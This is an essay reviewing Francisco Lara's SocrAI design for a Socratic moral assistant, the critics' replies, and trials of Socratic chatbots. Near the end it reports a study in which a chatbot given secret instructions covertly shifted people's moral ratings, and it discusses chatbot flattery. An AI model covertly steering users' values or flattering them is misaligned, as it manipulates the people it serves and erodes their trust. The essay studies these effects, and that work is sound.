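# Critics of Francisco Lara's Socratic AI assistant and the replies

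## What did Lara propose?

SocrAI is a design for a conversational program that would help people reason better about moral questions. It would ask users why they hold a view, whether their facts are right and whether their reasons fit together, but it would never tell them what they ought to do. Francisco Lara, a professor of moral philosophy at the University of Granada, developed the idea with Jan Deckers of Newcastle University. They later recalled that it grew out of Lara's research visit to Newcastle in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) presented the first version and came out in print in 2020. Lara named and extended the design the year after. When Nautilus interviewed a researcher about it, some time after ChatGPT had become famous, a few companies had contacted Lara, but nobody had brought such an assistant to market.

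The proposal belongs to a debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate attempt to make people morally better. Schools, churches and novelists have attempted this for centuries, but since the early 2000s philosophers have argued mostly about biological means, such as giving people oxytocin or serotonin, or stimulating the brain magnetically, to make them more trusting and cooperative. Some philosophers think the need is so urgent that such treatment should be compulsory. Lara and Deckers think biological enhancement misses most of what morality involves. Trusting untrustworthy people, or cooperating with people who intend to exploit you, doesn't make you morally better. A moral person also has to understand the situation, deliberate well and act for reasons, and they suggest that software could help with this.

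### Machines that decide and machines that advise

Lara and Deckers contrast their assistant with two rival uses of AI. In the first, which they call exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes the moral decisions and people comply, either because an implant steers their behaviour or because a machine or a government penalises anyone who deviates. Supporters point out that a machine would be impartial and consistent and would never tire.

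Lara and Deckers raise five objections. First, no ethical theory is generally accepted, so many users would be obeying a morality they reject. Second, designers make errors and circuits fail. Third, a fixed system would freeze morality at the date of its programming, so a machine from the nineteenth century would have preserved that century's views on slavery and women. Fourth, people who only obey would lose the habit of judging for themselves. Fifth, Lara and Deckers think a computer cannot make moral judgments because it lacks the emotional sensitivity that such judgments require. They imagine a man about to boil some unknown shellfish that look like mussels when the animals speak to him. He might be moved to stop, but they think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels.

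In auxiliary enhancement, the machine gives advice based on values the user has supplied, and the user makes the decision. Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed such a system in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, where the user picks values from a list and ranks them. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed another in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. In one of their examples, a shopper who cares about animals has no time at the supermarket to find out which eggs are really free range, so the software finds out for her. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this." Someone who wants to be a good Catholic but is unsure what that requires in a given situation could choose a version that Catholic experts had helped to program. Every version would share a few basic filters, such as a ban on advising anyone to kill or steal.

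Lara and Deckers complain that the user of such an adviser stays passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject the output. She need not understand how the advice follows from her values, and if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. They also complain that her values go unquestioned. She can change her ranking at any time, but people seldom revise their values and may be even less inclined to when a reliable machine seems to have endorsed the result.

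That second complaint is not entirely fair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who expected their adviser to unsettle people. A user who declared herself a utilitarian might be told to give most of her income to charity, and then reconsider the theory or her spending. But her reflection in this example is a by-product of advice she finds unsettling. When the advice matches what she already wanted to do, she has little reason to re-examine her principles, even though she may most need to in those cases.

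Lara and Deckers want the questioning to happen every time. Their labels are slightly inconsistent, since they contrast their design with "other auxiliary approaches", which implies that it is auxiliary too, but the difference in method is clear. The user proposes a solution to her problem, the program questions it, she defends or revises it, and she makes the final decision. Nobody enters a set of values beforehand. Lara and Deckers model the program on Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped other people deliver their own ideas. They drop Plato's doctrine that learning is recollection from earlier lives, and they do not seek definitions of the virtues.

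They also had more modest precedents, including a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students had to say at intervals whether doctors should grant his request. In between, the program showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer that might change their minds.

### The six functions at work

The 2019 design gives the assistant six functions. An invented example, not taken from Lara and Deckers, shows how these functions would work together. Ana works for a building firm. Her colleague Tom has sent a client an estimate with a wrong figure, and Ana has decided to hide the mistake out of loyalty, because Tom once covered for her. She tells the assistant what she has decided and why.

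She says that the client will never notice and will lose nothing. Both are factual claims, and a moral judgment that depends on a false factual claim has to be revised. The program would provide empirical support by searching its data for what tends to happen with errors of this sort and showing her the findings. Lara and Deckers say that if the facts go against her, the system should "require" her to modify the judgment.

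The next task is conceptual clarity. Lara and Deckers include "What do you mean with this word?" among their sample questions, and Ana's word is "loyalty". Loyalty to Tom could mean sparing him humiliation, keeping quiet in front of the boss, or shielding him from every consequence of what he did. Only the last supports deceiving the client. The program would draw on dictionaries and records of usage, and also on specialists in ethics, because words like "guilt" and "person" involve moral assumptions.

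Suppose Ana then mentions that a garage once hid a botched repair from her, and that it had no right to. The program applies argumentative logic and asks, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" She may reply that they are not, since the garage hid the truth for money and she is doing it for a friend. That is a reasonable answer, and the program next asks whether the motive makes any difference to the person who isn't told.

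As a more ambitious part of this function, Lara and Deckers want the program to press the user for an ultimate criterion behind all their judgments. If Ana defends silence one day as best for everyone, and the next day defends keeping a promise whatever the consequences, the program should ask her which higher principle reconciles the two. Some moral philosophers, including W. D. Ross, have held that there is no such principle and that duties compete, so asking for one already leans towards one side of an old debate.

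To test for ethical plausibility, the program would show Ana what the main moral theories imply about concealment, along with common opinion and the law. Lara and Deckers include common opinion because they think pure logic can lead people to foolish conclusions. The question "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is meant to slow her down without implying that the majority is right. The program would also check for her personal limitations. Ana decided at eleven at night, in a hot office, having skipped dinner. Sensors would detect her hunger, her fatigue and the heat, and the program would warn her that this is a poor time to make an important decision.

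The sixth function is advice on carrying the decision out. Lara and Deckers model it on software that helps doctors get from symptoms to a treatment. If Ana decides to tell the client, the program might suggest that she speak to Tom first and bring a corrected figure. But she might answer every question patiently and still intend to keep quiet. Nothing in the six functions gives the program grounds to refuse her, and it has no counterpart to Giubilini and Savulescu's filters, so on a plain reading of the design it would help her conceal the mistake.

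Many of the sample questions also imply a verdict. The program can't ask Ana whether she is aware of a contradiction, for example, unless it has already concluded that there is one.

### What the 2021 paper added

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, called the assistant SocrAI and based it on the idea of autonomy. He is concerned with autonomy as self-determination, which requires that a person has reflected on the values behind her actions and found that she identifies with them, and that she has enough confidence and self-control to live by them. Autonomy can also mean having the option to act otherwise, including the option to do wrong. Lara sets that sense aside because a person so honest that lying is never a real option for her is no less free than a liar.

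Lara uses this as a test for every kind of moral enhancement. A drug that makes someone kinder fails it, even if she consents, because the drug bypasses her reasoning. Some nudges fail it too. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to make one response more likely, without removing options or adding real incentives. Lara doesn't object to nudges that get people to stop and think, but he does object to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular moral view. His example is hypothetical companion robots that would encourage behaviour in line with John Rawls's principles of justice.

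Lara commits SocrAI to procedural neutrality so that users end up with values that are really theirs, not the designer's. It holds users to standards of good reasoning but takes no side on what is right or good. He draws on *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, in which Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) identified abilities that would make anyone's moral judgments more reliable, without assuming which judgments are correct: logic, conceptual understanding, knowledge of the facts, openness to revision, empathy and the control of bias.

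In one of their examples, someone believes that all corrupt politicians deserve punishment, however mild the corruption. She also believes that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that he should go unpunished. She cannot consistently hold all three beliefs, but logic alone does not determine which one she should give up. Lara is confident that such consistency tests would still eliminate many widely accepted moral positions.

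Lara adds cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels, to the six functions proposed in 2019. He leaves out the wish to help because it would bring in a substantive value. Users would train this ability in virtual reality. Ana, for example, could put on a headset and take the client's place at the meeting where the error comes to light. Rueda and Lara (2020), in *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement*, had already recommended embodying people in avatars and using reason to guide the resulting empathy.

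The philosopher Erick Ramirez and colleagues objected that such uses of virtual reality manipulate people by making them believe something impossible, that they are someone else. The title of Lara and Rueda's (2021) reply states its main point: *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone" but for "Being in Someone Else's Shoes"*. A different difficulty seems to me harder to answer on Lara's own terms, because he says that moral values must be justifiable from a standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration.

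Ana's reason for staying silent is loyalty, which gives a friend's interests extra weight. Training her to take that standpoint is therefore not quite neutral in her case.

### Could it beat a human Socrates?

Lara devotes the last part of his paper to whether a machine would question Ana better than a trained philosopher could. He imagines a human instructor with the same method, neutrality and access to databases. The machine would process more information without tiring, and could monitor whether the user was fit to decide. It would be expensive at first, but prices would fall and governments could subsidise it, and it would then be available at any hour and in many languages. Lara thought humans were still much better at conversation, because the assistants of the time were slow and missed nuance, though he suggests in a footnote (Lara 2021) that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, might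 close the gap.

Lara also expects a machine to be more neutral, since it lacks the biased emotions that evolution gave humans. Because its users do have emotions, he asks designers not to give it a human or animal shape or make it imitate the user's moods. This reverses the advice he gave with Deckers in 2019, when they suggested that users would have more trust in an assistant attuned to their personality and emotional state. By 2021 Lara thought this affinity could make users dependent and leave them open to manipulation.

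Neither teacher works directly on the will, and a person can know what is right and not do it. Lara answers that good arguments can stir desires, especially when people have reached the conclusions by their own effort. He thinks SocrAI would do this better because people expect machines to be free of many human failings, and because virtual reality would make other people's perspectives vivid. He admits that the process will often be unpleasant, and that only those who already see some value in an examined life will submit to it.

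Lara argues that SocrAI could outdo a human teacher if its ability to converse improves, people can get access to it, and its designers take precautions, such as keeping it from working directly on users' emotions and letting users see where its information comes from. Conversational ability looked like the hardest condition to meet in 2021, and progress in language models has since helped most with that one. Lara's comparison is an argument about two imagined teachers, and he reports no trial in which people learned from either.

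Critics have attacked three assumptions in this proposal. The first is that a program can and should be neutral about substantive values. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, would prefer several AI mentors with views of their own. The second is that a machine can do the questioning. Lara and Deckers deny that computers can make moral judgments, but SocrAI would have to assess Ana's answers before choosing its next question. The third is that practice with the program builds a skill that Ana would keep after switching it off.

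## Should the assistant be neutral, or should there be several with views of their own?

Volkman and Gabriels agree with Lara that an artificial moral advisor should make people better at thinking for themselves, but they disagree with him about whether it should have opinions. They presented an early version of their alternative, *On the Limits of Safe Moral Enhancement through AI Mentors* (Gabriels and Volkman 2021), at an online conference in July 2021, days after Lara published his paper on SocrAI. The full argument followed in 2023.

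### A dilemma for moral advisers

Advisers that work from the values their users already have can serve people with different moralities, but Volkman and Gabriels, like Lara and Deckers before them, think they will improve their users only a little. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini and colleagues add that people's values keep changing and that people often don't recognise the values they hold, so an adviser might be working from values its user no longer has. This criticism applies to the adviser that Giubilini had earlier designed with Savulescu.

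Now suppose the designers build their own values into the adviser and it steers users towards them. This helps users who share those values, but a user who doesn't must either follow its advice or act in ways it classes as wrong. Volkman and Gabriels argue that, for her, the scheme has become exhaustive enhancement, in which the machine decides and people comply.

This second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a machine with views can only give orders. It could also give reasons, and a user who is persuaded by a good argument hasn't obeyed anyone. Volkman and Gabriels's own solution depends on this, since it consists of machines with views. Their objection is really to a single machine whose values set the standard for everybody.

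### A philosopher or a librarian

Volkman and Gabriels think SocrAI points in the right direction because it leaves people to improve their own judgment through dialogue. They prefer it to the philosopher Michał Klincewicz's proposal for a machine with moral commitments of its own that would try to argue users into them. But they don't think SocrAI is Socratic in a rich way, because the real Socrates, whom they call "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian," had a point of view and defended it.

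Lara had already dealt with part of this complaint in 2021, when he distinguished two ways of understanding Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates professes ignorance while relying on a doctrine, an approach Lara thinks makes people defensive. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates claims only a midwife's skill. Lara chose the midwife because he expected users to cooperate more willingly with a questioner who has no doctrine to lead them to. His reason applies less to a program that announces its views, though, because he thought users would fear being secretly led to a doctrine.

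Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that anyone can learn much about morality from such a thin set of standards. They cite the virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse, who wrote in 1991 that a moral theory is bound to be inadequate if any "clever adolescent" can apply it without grasping what is truly worthwhile. They add that near-future AI will probably judge no better than such an adolescent.

Hursthouse's remark doesn't transfer easily to SocrAI, because she was writing about theories that tell people what to do, and SocrAI leaves that to the user. The point about the quality of machine judgment also counts against the alternative of several assistants with their own views, because a program that can't judge well will also represent Stoicism poorly. Volkman and Gabriels reply that we don't require books to be moral agents before we learn from them, and that a program only has to be good enough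 to draw people into deeper practice. Lara could use the same arguments to defend SocrAI.

Their better argument is that people have improved their moral ideas through a long conversation among those who disagreed, carried on in speech and in books since ancient times. Volkman and Gabriels compare this to science. Individual scientists favour their own hypotheses, and the community corrects for it because other scientists favour different ones. Nobody tries to produce the same effect by training one scientist to have no hypotheses. On this view, a single neutral machine leaves out the disagreement that produces moral progress.

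### The library of mentors

Volkman and Gabriels therefore propose a modular system that might include a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, as well as more modern thinkers, each with a distinct point of view. They call these programs AI mentors, though they admit that the programs are tools and not really mentors. A tradition could have several competing mentors. The mentors would debate the user and possibly each other, and the transcript would grow into a book that the user helps to write, then edits and publishes.

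Developers could build the system one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels thought in 2023 that this was already feasible, and they pointed to a project that had trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its output for his own writing.

They give no sample conversation, but ancient texts suggest how two of the mentors might treat Ana, who has decided to hide Tom's wrong figure from a client because he once covered for her. A virtual Epictetus would begin by pointing out that her honesty is up to her, but the boss's reaction and the client's temper are not. In his *Handbook*, Epictetus imagines friends who want him to get money so that they can share it. He answers that he will if he can do it without losing his honour and trustworthiness, and he asks whether they would rather have the money or a trustworthy friend. The mentor could ask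 Ana whether Tom would rather have her lie or have a trustworthy friend, since by lying for him she would give up the trustworthiness that makes her friendship worth having.

A virtual Confucius would start closer to Ana's own view. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in this. So the mentor wouldn't treat loyalty as a bias for Ana to overcome. But Tom is a colleague, not her father, and elsewhere in the *Analects* a disciple asks himself daily whether he has been faithful in handling other people's affairs. Ana is handling some of the client's affairs. This mentor would press her on what she owes each man, and it might tell the Stoic that he has dismissed Tom's disgrace too quickly.

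Ana might end up telling the client after talking with either mentor or with SocrAI, but she has to do different things in these conversations. SocrAI asks what she means by "loyalty" and whether her judgments fit together. Each mentor gives her a worked-out account of loyalty that competes with hers, and she has to find what is wrong with it if she wants to keep her own.

Volkman and Gabriels would measure success as a philosophy teacher does, by the clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity a student shows in discussion. They say it is an empirical question whether talking to a program improves these qualities, and they report no trial of their system. They expect the system to make moral improvement harder, and they regard making it harder as a philosopher's proper job.

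This measure has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't cover conduct, so Ana could discuss loyalty profoundly and still hide the figure. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) uses a stricter test, on which people are morally enhanced only if their motives improve. Second, someone has to grade the answers, and a Stoic examiner and a Confucian one would probably disagree about which of Ana's was more sensitive.

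### Would a neutral assistant train sophists?

In 2021, two years before Volkman and Gabriels' paper, Lara raised a hard objection to his own proposal. The objection is that without some substantive value to measure against, no one can say that SocrAI's users have improved. They might only have become better at arguing for whatever they already wanted. Plato made the same complaint about the sophists, the professional teachers of argument in ancient Greece, and an assistant that trained people this way would be more like the sophists than like Socrates.

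Lara answers that he expects tests of consistency, precision and fact to eliminate many widely accepted positions. He says those that survive will be demanding and specific. He accepts that there will be more than one, and adds that the sophists were right that valid moral views don't always agree.

His answer would be more convincing if he named a widely accepted position that fails. Even if many positions fail, the bad ones may not be among them. Klincewicz made this point in a 2016 paper that Volkman and Gabriels discuss. If people start with the wrong values, a machine that makes them more thoughtful and consistent may only make them more consistently wrong. For example, a voter who wants all corrupt politicians punished except her favourite could become consistent by deciding that corruption never deserves punishment.

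Volkman and Gabriels think Klincewicz has a point but overstates it. Asking people to be consistent and well informed is already a small moral demand, and it helps anyone who has a decent outlook but applies it badly. It fails only with people who are "not even on the path". Volkman and Gabriels say that assuming people are in this condition leads back to exhaustive enhancement, since such people would just have to obey the machine. They again overlook persuasion, which is what Klincewicz proposed. Still, their reply is reasonable for someone like Ana, who cares about honesty and friendship but is unsure how to weigh them.

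An assistant that checks only consistency, precision and facts is no help with a consistent egoist, who knows the facts, uses words precisely and thinks that only his own interests matter. Lara and Deckers themselves used the egoist as an example in 2019, when they argued that computers can't make moral judgments. They said logic can't settle whether to follow an egoist's principles to their logical conclusions. If so, consistency, precision and facts don't settle it either. SocrAI needs something more to challenge him, and Lara provides it by requiring that moral values be justifiable from a standpoint of equal consideration for everyone. But that requirement makes it harder to call the assistant neutral.

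### How neutral are the standards?

Lara and Deckers concede that even the demand for consistency is a value judgment. They write that someone who denies that it is good to be consistent makes no logical error. Demanding consistency is therefore a small departure from neutrality, and few users would mind it.

Volkman and Gabriels attack consistency more directly, in a passage about Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser. They point out that killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing, yet we judge it differently from killing for gain. But a person who makes this distinction is still consistent, because she has a more detailed principle, as Ana had when she distinguished the garage's motive from her own. The example is an objection to rigid rules, but SocrAI would let users make such distinctions.

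An experiment that Volkman and Gabriels describe for another purpose raises a bigger problem. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most people condemned it and then searched for reasons, and many kept to their verdict after every reason had failed. Volkman and Gabriels explain that educated Western cultures don't teach people to articulate reasons based on sanctity, loyalty or authority. An assistant that keeps asking "Why?" would then be harder on users whose morality rests on these values than on users who care mostly about harm and fairness. Ana, whose reason is loyalty, might lose the argument because nobody taught her how to defend that reason.

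The demand for one ultimate criterion is even less neutral, since people who think, like Ross, that duties compete would reject the question. So would people who think that a wise person has to see what matters in each case. Hursthouse's remark has more force here than where Volkman and Gabriels use it, because a clever adolescent could apply a single principle that ranks all the others. Lara would lose little by dropping this demand. The program could show Ana that two of her principles conflict and let her reply that they do.

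Lara can't easily give up equal consideration. His design pairs it with cognitive empathy, which is fairly neutral by itself, since a swindler also needs to read people. The moral content comes from the requirement to take an impersonal standpoint.

A defender could say that this standpoint allows for loyalty, because everyone is better off in a world where friends stand by each other. But then Ana has to justify her loyalty by its benefits to people in general. A Confucian could object that this reverses the order, since concern for strangers grows out of devotion to family and friends. Lara therefore has to choose whether SocrAI should require equal consideration. Requiring it takes sides against some serious moral traditions, but without it SocrAI cannot challenge the egoist, who passes every other test.

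Lara's pluralism also involves a commitment. He says that several acceptable and irreconcilable sets of values can exist, and that SocrAI, unlike Socrates, wouldn't hold that there is one objective truth to aim for. Many religious believers and utilitarians think there is one. They could still use the assistant, but they would disagree with the view of morality behind it.

Richter (2026) complains in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that the ethical assumptions behind artificial moral experts usually go unstated. Lara states several of his own assumptions in his papers, but a user who saw only the assistant's questions could easily miss them. Someone who talks to a virtual Epictetus at least knows that she is talking to a Stoic, provided the underlying language model isn't biased toward other views.

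### Who stocks the library?

The mentors have their own problem with neutrality, because somebody has to decide which traditions get one. Volkman and Gabriels give no rule for this and expect the collection to grow piece by piece. Developers would probably start with thinkers who left a large body of writing, and traditions passed on by word of mouth would be poorly represented. Socrates wrote nothing, so developers would have to base a virtual Socrates mostly on Plato's writings.

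If there are several mentors with views of their own, the developers must decide whether to include one for egoism or white supremacy. To refuse any, they need a standard. If the standard is substantive, the designers are again deciding which values are acceptable. If it is procedural and admits only views that are coherent and consistent with the facts, they have adopted Lara's test. If they refuse none, an egoist can pick the mentor who agrees with him and leave the others out of the transcript, which he edits.

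Volkman and Gabriels do want the system as a whole to be neutral. They write that it approaches the neutrality of a marketplace of ideas, and that this suits "an excellent librarian". Their proposal therefore still has a neutral librarian, which gives users access to philosophers with views of their own. The rules of the debate also have moral content. They include tolerance and mutual respect, which Volkman and Gabriels call meta-virtues, and some of the traditions in the system have rejected both.

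Lara and Deckers wrote in 2019 that offering people several rival machines makes disagreement worse, because the machines would give different answers and users could never reach agreement. They were writing about machines that make people's decisions for them, so this objection applies less well to AI mentors, which don't decide anything and would answer one another's arguments. Their milder complaint about advisers that work from the user's values applies better. They doubted that people who chose different versions would come any closer to agreeing. The same could happen with mentors if a Stoic only ever consulted Epictetus, and nothing in Volkman and Gabriels' proposal prevents it.

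The two designs are otherwise closer than the argument suggests. SocrAI would tell users what the main moral theories imply about their problem, and Lara wants it to present the widest possible range of options that meet its standards. Both sides also cite John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, Lara and Deckers for the need for dissent and Volkman and Gabriels for its "experiments in living".

The remaining difference is that SocrAI would only tell Ana what Stoics think about deceiving a client, while a Stoic mentor would defend the Stoic view and keep arguing after her first answer. Mill favoured hearing a view defended. He wrote that one has to hear an opponent's case from people who actually believe it, not just from one's own teachers. But if AI mentors are only tools, as Volkman and Gabriels say, none of them meets his condition.

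Landes and colleagues offer a way to judge this difference by distinguishing between deferring to someone and being inspired by them. You defer to a friend if you take her word that it is raining, and you are inspired by her if she points at the window and you look and see for yourself. They want machines that inspire people in this sense, so they endorse Lara's Socratic model, although they know Volkman and Gabriels' paper.

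Yet they also observe that a question can work as a command, as in "Are you *sure* you want to order steak?", and that a statement can prompt reflection. Being told that steak is the right choice because it will give you the most pleasure can make you ask whether pleasure is a good enough reason. By this reasoning, a mentor with strong opinions could serve people as well as SocrAI does if they argue with what it tells them, and a neutral questioner could do harm if they treat its questions as hints.

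As of late 2026, neither Lara nor his co-authors appear to have published a reply to Volkman and Gabriels. The closest is Lara's 2021 comment on a different proposal, Klincewicz's idea of robots that encourage people to practise Stoicism. Lara approved of it because the exercises would free people from worries that get in the way of clear thinking. Volkman and Gabriels count Klincewicz's idea as one possible module of their system.

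By 2024 Lara had changed his mind. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy*, Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López (2024) object that such robots aren't neutral, since they promote one idea of the good life, and that Stoic practice might make people calmer and more contented without improving their moral decisions. These are fair objections to a virtual Epictetus working alone, but they have less force against one that must defend its advice to Ana while a virtual Confucius disagrees.

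## Can a machine be made to question people as Socrates did?

Lara and Deckers argued in 2019 that no computer can make a moral judgment. Two years later Lara wrote that SocrAI would "itself make ethical judgements about the user's answers". The two claims are compatible only if SocrAI can do its work with a simpler kind of judgment, and Lara thinks it can.

### Geoff and the shellfish

The 2019 argument uses the example of Geoff, the man with the talking shellfish, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and sees nothing wrong with it. In a simpler version of the story, he finds ordinary mussels on an island beach and cooks them. A computer could reproduce his reasoning: people may kill mussels for food, Geoff is a person, so Geoff may kill mussels for food. But Lara and Deckers point out that the computer reasons this way only because somebody programmed it to be consistent. It hasn't judged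 that consistency is good. They call that a synthetic judgment because logic alone can't establish it.

The talking shellfish belong to a species nobody has seen before, and Lara and Deckers think a computer could only check them against features its programmers had listed in advance. They accept that it might recognise a new human face and give it the same moral weight as other faces, but not that it could be struck by something outside its categories. That takes emotional sensitivity, and they know of no computer more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair.

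The example is dated, because a current language model doesn't work from a list of morally relevant features. If Geoff typed that his dinner had spoken to him, the model would very probably tell him to turn off the stove, since it has learned from much human writing in which talking animals aren't food. Lara and Deckers could answer that this is mimicry, and they granted in 2019 that computers may mimic synthetic judgments, though less reliably than logical ones. But the example would then show at most that the machine wouldn't care about the animals, not that it would advise Geoff badly, and a program that only asks questions may not need to care.

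### Judging by formal standards

In 2021 Lara classed SocrAI as an artificial moral agent, a program that makes moral assessments without a person guiding it at the time. He placed it one level below the top of a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. The top level requires consciousness and free will, while programs at SocrAI's level contain explicit principles and apply them to new cases. Its principles would cover how to reason well, but not what is right. It could therefore tell Ana, who is hiding Tom's wrong figure from a client, that two of her claims conflict, without judging whether she should own up.

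That works for a plain contradiction, but it is less convincing for the choice of the next question. Ana hasn't said who typed the estimate, what day it went out, or whether the client has borrowed money because of it. By formal standards these are all missing facts. A good questioner asks about the loan and ignores the typing because she knows that harm matters morally and typing doesn't. Checking for consistency raises the same problem. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so a demand to treat like cases alike can't be applied until someone decides which differences count. When Ana says that the garage hid its mistake for money and she is acting for a friend, SocrAI has to decide whether that difference counts.

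Lara could reply that the program would use the main moral theories, which the 2019 design supplies, to decide which questions are relevant. It could ask about harm because utilitarians care about harm, and about promises because Kantians care about promises, without endorsing either theory. This partly answers the objection, but the questions still have to come in some order, and a user who gives up after three will have faced only the three that the program put first.

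*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises a related objection, that Lara and Deckers want an assistant that reasons explicitly about the user's case but never specify which patterns of reasoning it should follow. The objection is fair, because their 2019 paper gives standards and sample questions but no procedure for getting from an answer to the next question.

### From Project Debater to language models

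Lara proposed that engineers write the standards of good reasoning into SocrAI and that the program learn from experience how to apply them to different users. It might learn, for instance, that users become more precise if it doesn't correct their vague words and follows their argument to the end. He expected SocrAI to be easier to build than a machine that acts rightly, because designers who code moral principles must decide what happens when the principles conflict, whereas conceptual precision seldom conflicts with logic. He also thought the learning would be safe, because a program that only asks for better arguments can't learn to recommend something wrong.

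Lara's main model was Project Debater, an IBM system that debates people. It searches legal and academic databases for well-made arguments, extracts evidence for and against a claim, and builds a case from it. Lara expected even more from GPT-3, but warned that engineers would have to give such systems a goal other than persuasion. He admitted that conversation was the weak point.

He also wrote, mistakenly, that GPT-3 needed no pre-training on a large body of text. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words, which gave it its abilities and whatever moral leanings the text contained. Those leanings are a difficulty for a machine that is supposed to have none.

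Language models have since removed most of the difficulty of holding a conversation. They have also made the standards easier to code, because a developer can now write them in ordinary English as instructions to the model. Several groups have built Socratic chatbots this way, mostly for schools.

### What the trials found

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot*, adapted two small versions of Meta's Llama 2 model to act as a Socratic tutor, using 600 examples from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The tutor held 20 short conversations on each of five questions from a school course on the theory of knowledge, such as whether replicability is necessary in the production of knowledge. A language model scored the student's replies for critical thinking, from 0 to 1. Students of the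 Socratic tutors averaged 0.67 and 0.70, compared with 0.58 for a basic tutor and 0.31 for one that produced nonsense.

These figures provide little evidence about people, because the student was also a language model, instructed to answer in one sentence and avoid complex ideas. The basic tutor was instructed not to help. Other scores in the study measured how closely the student's words matched a prepared summary. The summary for the replicability question included the claim that replicability is crucial, so a student who reasoned her way to the opposite view would have scored lower.

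The same group has since tried a successor, Maike, on real pupils. Maike reads a pupil's essay, labels each claim and premise strong or weak, and drafts eight questions about the weaknesses. A separate step picks one of the questions, and the pupil never sees the labels. Looking first for the weakest part of the argument is a practical way to choose the next question. With Ana, the program would have to label "Tom once covered for me" as a strong or weak reason without showing her the label.

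Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, published in November. At four Swiss secondary schools, 65 pupils wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. They then had about an hour to revise it with either Maike or a simpler chatbot, assigned at random. The researchers left out three pupils who barely engaged with the task. Teachers who didn't know which chatbot a pupil had used gave the final essay a higher overall mark than the first version in 12 of 30 cases with Maike and 13 of 32 with the simpler chatbot. Three essays got worse, all in the comparison group, but logical cogency improved for 11 pupils in that group and only 5 with Maike.

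Maike seemed to change the conversations. Of the messages the researchers could classify, 56 per cent in the Maike group engaged with the argument itself, compared with 44 per cent in the other group. The related test was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The trial compared an elaborate questioner with a simpler tutoring chatbot that was also instructed to withhold answers and essay text, so the result doesn't show that Socratic questioning failed. An earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Favero and colleagues describe, tested the effect of questions more directly. People spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw.

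None of this is moral reasoning. Critical thinking is largely about whether reasons support a conclusion. Ana also has to see whose interests are at stake and how much they count, and she could write a tidier defence of her silence without getting any better at that. The teachers in the Swiss trial tried to grade how fairly an essay treated opposing views, which is closer to moral reasoning, but their marks agreed no better than chance and the researchers dropped the measure. Anyone who wants to test SocrAI will find it even harder to get graders to agree.

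Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) come nearer to Lara's idea in *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*. They gave language models different personas and ran dialogues on six moral scenarios. The Socratic persona was better at prompting reflection in existential dilemmas, a "guardian angel" did best in medical crises, where people needed emotional support, and a model of virtue did best overall. Six scenarios are too few to rank teaching styles, but the result is mildly encouraging for Volkman and Gabriels, since a model of virtue, unlike a neutral questioner, has a character of its own.

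### Leanings and flattery

A questioner built on a language model inherits the model's tendencies. Richter reports a 2026 study in which Pfeffer and colleagues found that more recent versions of ChatGPT give mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. SocrAI wouldn't give answers, but the same leaning could affect what it asks. It might ask Ana "Will anyone lose by it?" long before "Did the client trust you to be honest?", or never ask the second question. Each question would be fair by itself, so she would have no way to spot the pattern.

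People can miss this sort of influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the wrongness of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. The participants then discussed the cases with two chatbots. For half the cases, one chatbot had secret instructions to push their ratings towards the middle. For the rest, the other kept to non-moral topics. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the shifts remained and were, if anything, slightly larger. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the steering.

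That sign is indirect, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, though the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. Their chatbot was also trying to persuade, and one that merely leaned towards a view would presumably have less effect. But the experiment does undermine one safeguard, that users might sense when a supposedly neutral program was pushing them.

Flattery, the tendency to agree with the user, would damage SocrAI in a different way. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) explains that decisions about helping others are especially exposed to it because they have no objectively correct answer, so a flattering adviser can easily justify whatever the user wants to do. In the paper's experiment, people discussed such a decision with a chatbot, with another participant or with nobody. They preferred the chatbot's advice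 to the human's, but neither changed what they did when there were real incentives. This finding somewhat eases the worry about flattery, but it offers less support for the hope that conversation will improve conduct.

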